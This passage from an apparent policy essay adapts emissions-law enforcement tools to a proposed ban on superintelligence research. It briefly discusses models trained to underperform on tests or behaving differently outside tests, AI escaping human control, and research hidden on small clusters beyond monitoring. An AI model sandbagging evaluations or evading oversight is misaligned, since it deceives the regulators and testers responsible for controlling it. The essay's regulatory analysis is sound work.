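Scher proposes that at least five employees in different divisions each certify that no forbidden research is active or planned. This would be cheap, but he thinks it would not work against a highly competent violator. Rewarding whistleblowers would make it more effective. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

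Independent accuracy tests are worth keeping too, even though AI testers have no equivalent of a certified gas cylinder. The testers should choose the harness and the number of attempts, and publish their conclusions without needing the company's approval. They could also work inside the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests doing the same at AI companies. He also recommends testing models for unexplained gains in capability, which might indicate forbidden research. He thinks such a result can justify an investigation but can't prove a violation.

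The Clean Air Act prohibits making, selling or installing defeat devices, which are vehicle parts whose main effect is to bypass or disable emission controls. Volkswagen used such devices to cheat on emissions tests. A superintelligence ban could similarly make it an offence to train a model to do badly in tests, or to hide settings that would raise its score.

Some features that lower a score have a good purpose. Car makers may reduce pollution controls in limited circumstances to protect an engine, and AI companies train models to refuse requests for help with hacking. A developer should be allowed to keep those refusals in its products but required to give testers a version without them.

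A model might also learn to underperform on tests without anyone intending it. Prosecuting the engineers would then be unfair, but the regulator still couldn't safely accept the low score. The missing-data rule lets the regulator treat the test as invalid without accusing anyone of fraud. As with cars, the testers would first have to discover that the model behaves differently outside tests.

### Limits that tighten by default

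The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its performance standards for new sources at least every eight years. A compute limit would need review far more often. If training efficiency triples each year, then after eight years an unchanged limit would allow models that would take 6,561 times the limit to train today.

The American bill provides for annual adjustments, and the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow changes to its limits after it takes effect. But agencies miss deadlines, and a later government might want a weaker ban. According to Wilkins, the head of the new department would have total authority to define "advanced" AI. An official who opposed the ban could use that authority to set the threshold so high that the ban covered nobody.

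A better statute would reduce the limit automatically. If Congress expected a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, a limit of 10^25 operations would fall to 6.4 × 10^24 after three months and 1.7 × 10^24 after a year. The regulator could tighten it faster, but only Congress could loosen it. The limit would sometimes be too strict, and it would then restrict developers of harmless systems until Congress acted.

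### Research without a smokestack

All these tools work only if the regulator can find the activity. The research that makes training more efficient is much harder to find than a power station or a large training run. Scher cites an earlier study by Peter Barnett of the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these methods with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, or around 10^21 operations in total, which eight chips could perform in a day and a half. Scher knows of no detection method that could reliably find every such cluster, and the draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 chips outside monitored facilities anyway.

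Scher is uncertain how easily governments could verify a research ban, and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. One reason for optimism is that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so serious researchers eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect. If they try to use a monitored data centre, inspectors can review the training code for previously unknown methods. Researchers could still work secretly on a small cluster, but they would have trouble applying the results to a large model.

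The inspectors could also watch people. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands have the skills to advance the most capable systems. These people talk to colleagues, keep notes and sometimes change their minds about their work. Scher lists 28 ways to check or support compliance, and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective against secret projects. Governments could introduce both fairly easily, along with interviews and signed statements, but methods for verifying how chips are used still need substantial development.

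A legal ban would also discourage most people from doing frontier research. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold annual gain in efficiency would become a gain of about 12%. The compute limit could then fall much more slowly.

This reply is persuasive as long as people do the research, but it becomes much weaker once AI can do it, because an AI system doesn't gossip or resign, and its owner can copy it onto another small cluster. Scher acknowledges this and says that only compute would then be necessary. He suggests, among other things, making chips run only approved models, which would apply the missing-data principle in hardware. He notes that the closest precedent, the software locks on films and music, has a poor record.

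Powers like these can also be abused. A government that can search researchers' computers and question their colleagues could use the same authority against critics, as Scher warns. Powers may also go unused, as with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand short-notice inspections that the host can't refuse. No member has ever demanded one. A statute should require a judge's approval for intrusive searches and specify when the regulator must request a search.

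### Averaging, trading and affordable fines

A ban should leave out a few parts of emissions law that depend heavily on harm being proportional to emissions. One is averaging, because lower scores later don't make a system safe once it has escaped human control.

Emissions law also lets companies trade allowances. Suppose one power station can remove a ton of sulphur dioxide for $200 and another for $600. If the first removes an extra 1,000 tons and sells its spare allowances to the second for $400 each, each station ends up $200,000 better off and total emissions stay the same. This works because a ton does roughly the same harm whichever station emits it, although location makes some difference.

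With a threshold, the largest single system matters more than the total. In the earlier example, the dangerous level was equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100. If two developers each have a system that scores 65, the risk of catastrophe is 12.5%. If one sells five points of its allowance to the other, their systems score 60 and 70, and the risk doubles to 25% even though the total is still 130.

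A fine that a company can afford has a similar effect to buying an allowance. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the fine in S. 2938 as at least $1 million a day. That is $365 million a year, less than 0.4% of the $100 billion that the hypothetical developer expected from superintelligence. A court could impose more, but a company that expected the minimum might treat it as a business expense.

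The Sanders and Casar bill relies more on sanctions that stop the activity. Tom's Guide reports that companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit related assets and intellectual property, and Wilkins adds that individuals could be barred from the industry for ten years. Fines remain useful for late reports and badly kept records, where delay or error does limited harm, but a developer should never be able to continue a forbidden run by paying a fine.

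### Safety plans as a supplement

AI development fits Coglianese and Lazer's description of an industry suited to management-based rules, because firms differ widely and the regulator can't easily measure the output. Such rules could require a developer to identify the ways a training run might become dangerous, set a warning level for each, and name someone with the power to stop the run.

Coglianese and Lazer also warned that a firm may write a good plan and then ignore it, especially when safety conflicts with profit. The conflict is extreme for a developer that expects a huge reward from the banned system. The regulator also needs enough expertise to recognise a bad plan. METR's staff could see the weaknesses in Anthropic's February risk report, but few government inspectors know as much about AI.

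Plans are more useful for exposing mistakes and false excuses. Scher would have organisations register research plans in advance, which could catch accidental violations and make it harder for deliberate violators to claim ignorance. The regulator could also hold unannounced drills requiring the named person to stop a training run within an hour. A company that failed would lose its permit until it passed. But the regulator should never accept a good plan as an excuse for a system that crosses the limit or that nobody has tested.

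### Which tools to keep, adapt or drop

| Tool | Condition needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Permit before construction | None of the three, but the regulator needs a reliable prediction | Keep for data centres; for training runs, add stops for testing |
| Missing-data rule | Measurement that usually works | Adapt by treating an untested or untestable model as over the limit |
| Surrogate readings | A known link between the reading and the regulated quantity | Adapt by using them for compute and training, never as proof of low capability |
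| Certification by a named official | None of the three, but the signatory must be able to discover the truth | Keep, with several signatories and rewards for whistleblowers |
| Independent accuracy test | Repeatable measurement | Adapt because a high score can justify an order to stop, but a low score doesn't prove compliance |
| Ban on defeat devices | A way to compare behaviour inside and outside the test | Adapt by punishing deliberate cheating and treating other distorted tests as missing data |
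| Scheduled revision | Time to correct | Adapt by tightening the limit automatically |
| Management-based rules | None of the three, but the regulator must be able to judge and enforce the plans | Adapt as a supplement only |
| Averaging | Proportional harm and time to correct | Drop |
| Trading allowances | Proportional harm | Drop |
| Fines that let a firm pay to exceed the limit | Proportional harm and time to correct | Drop, except for minor failures in reporting |
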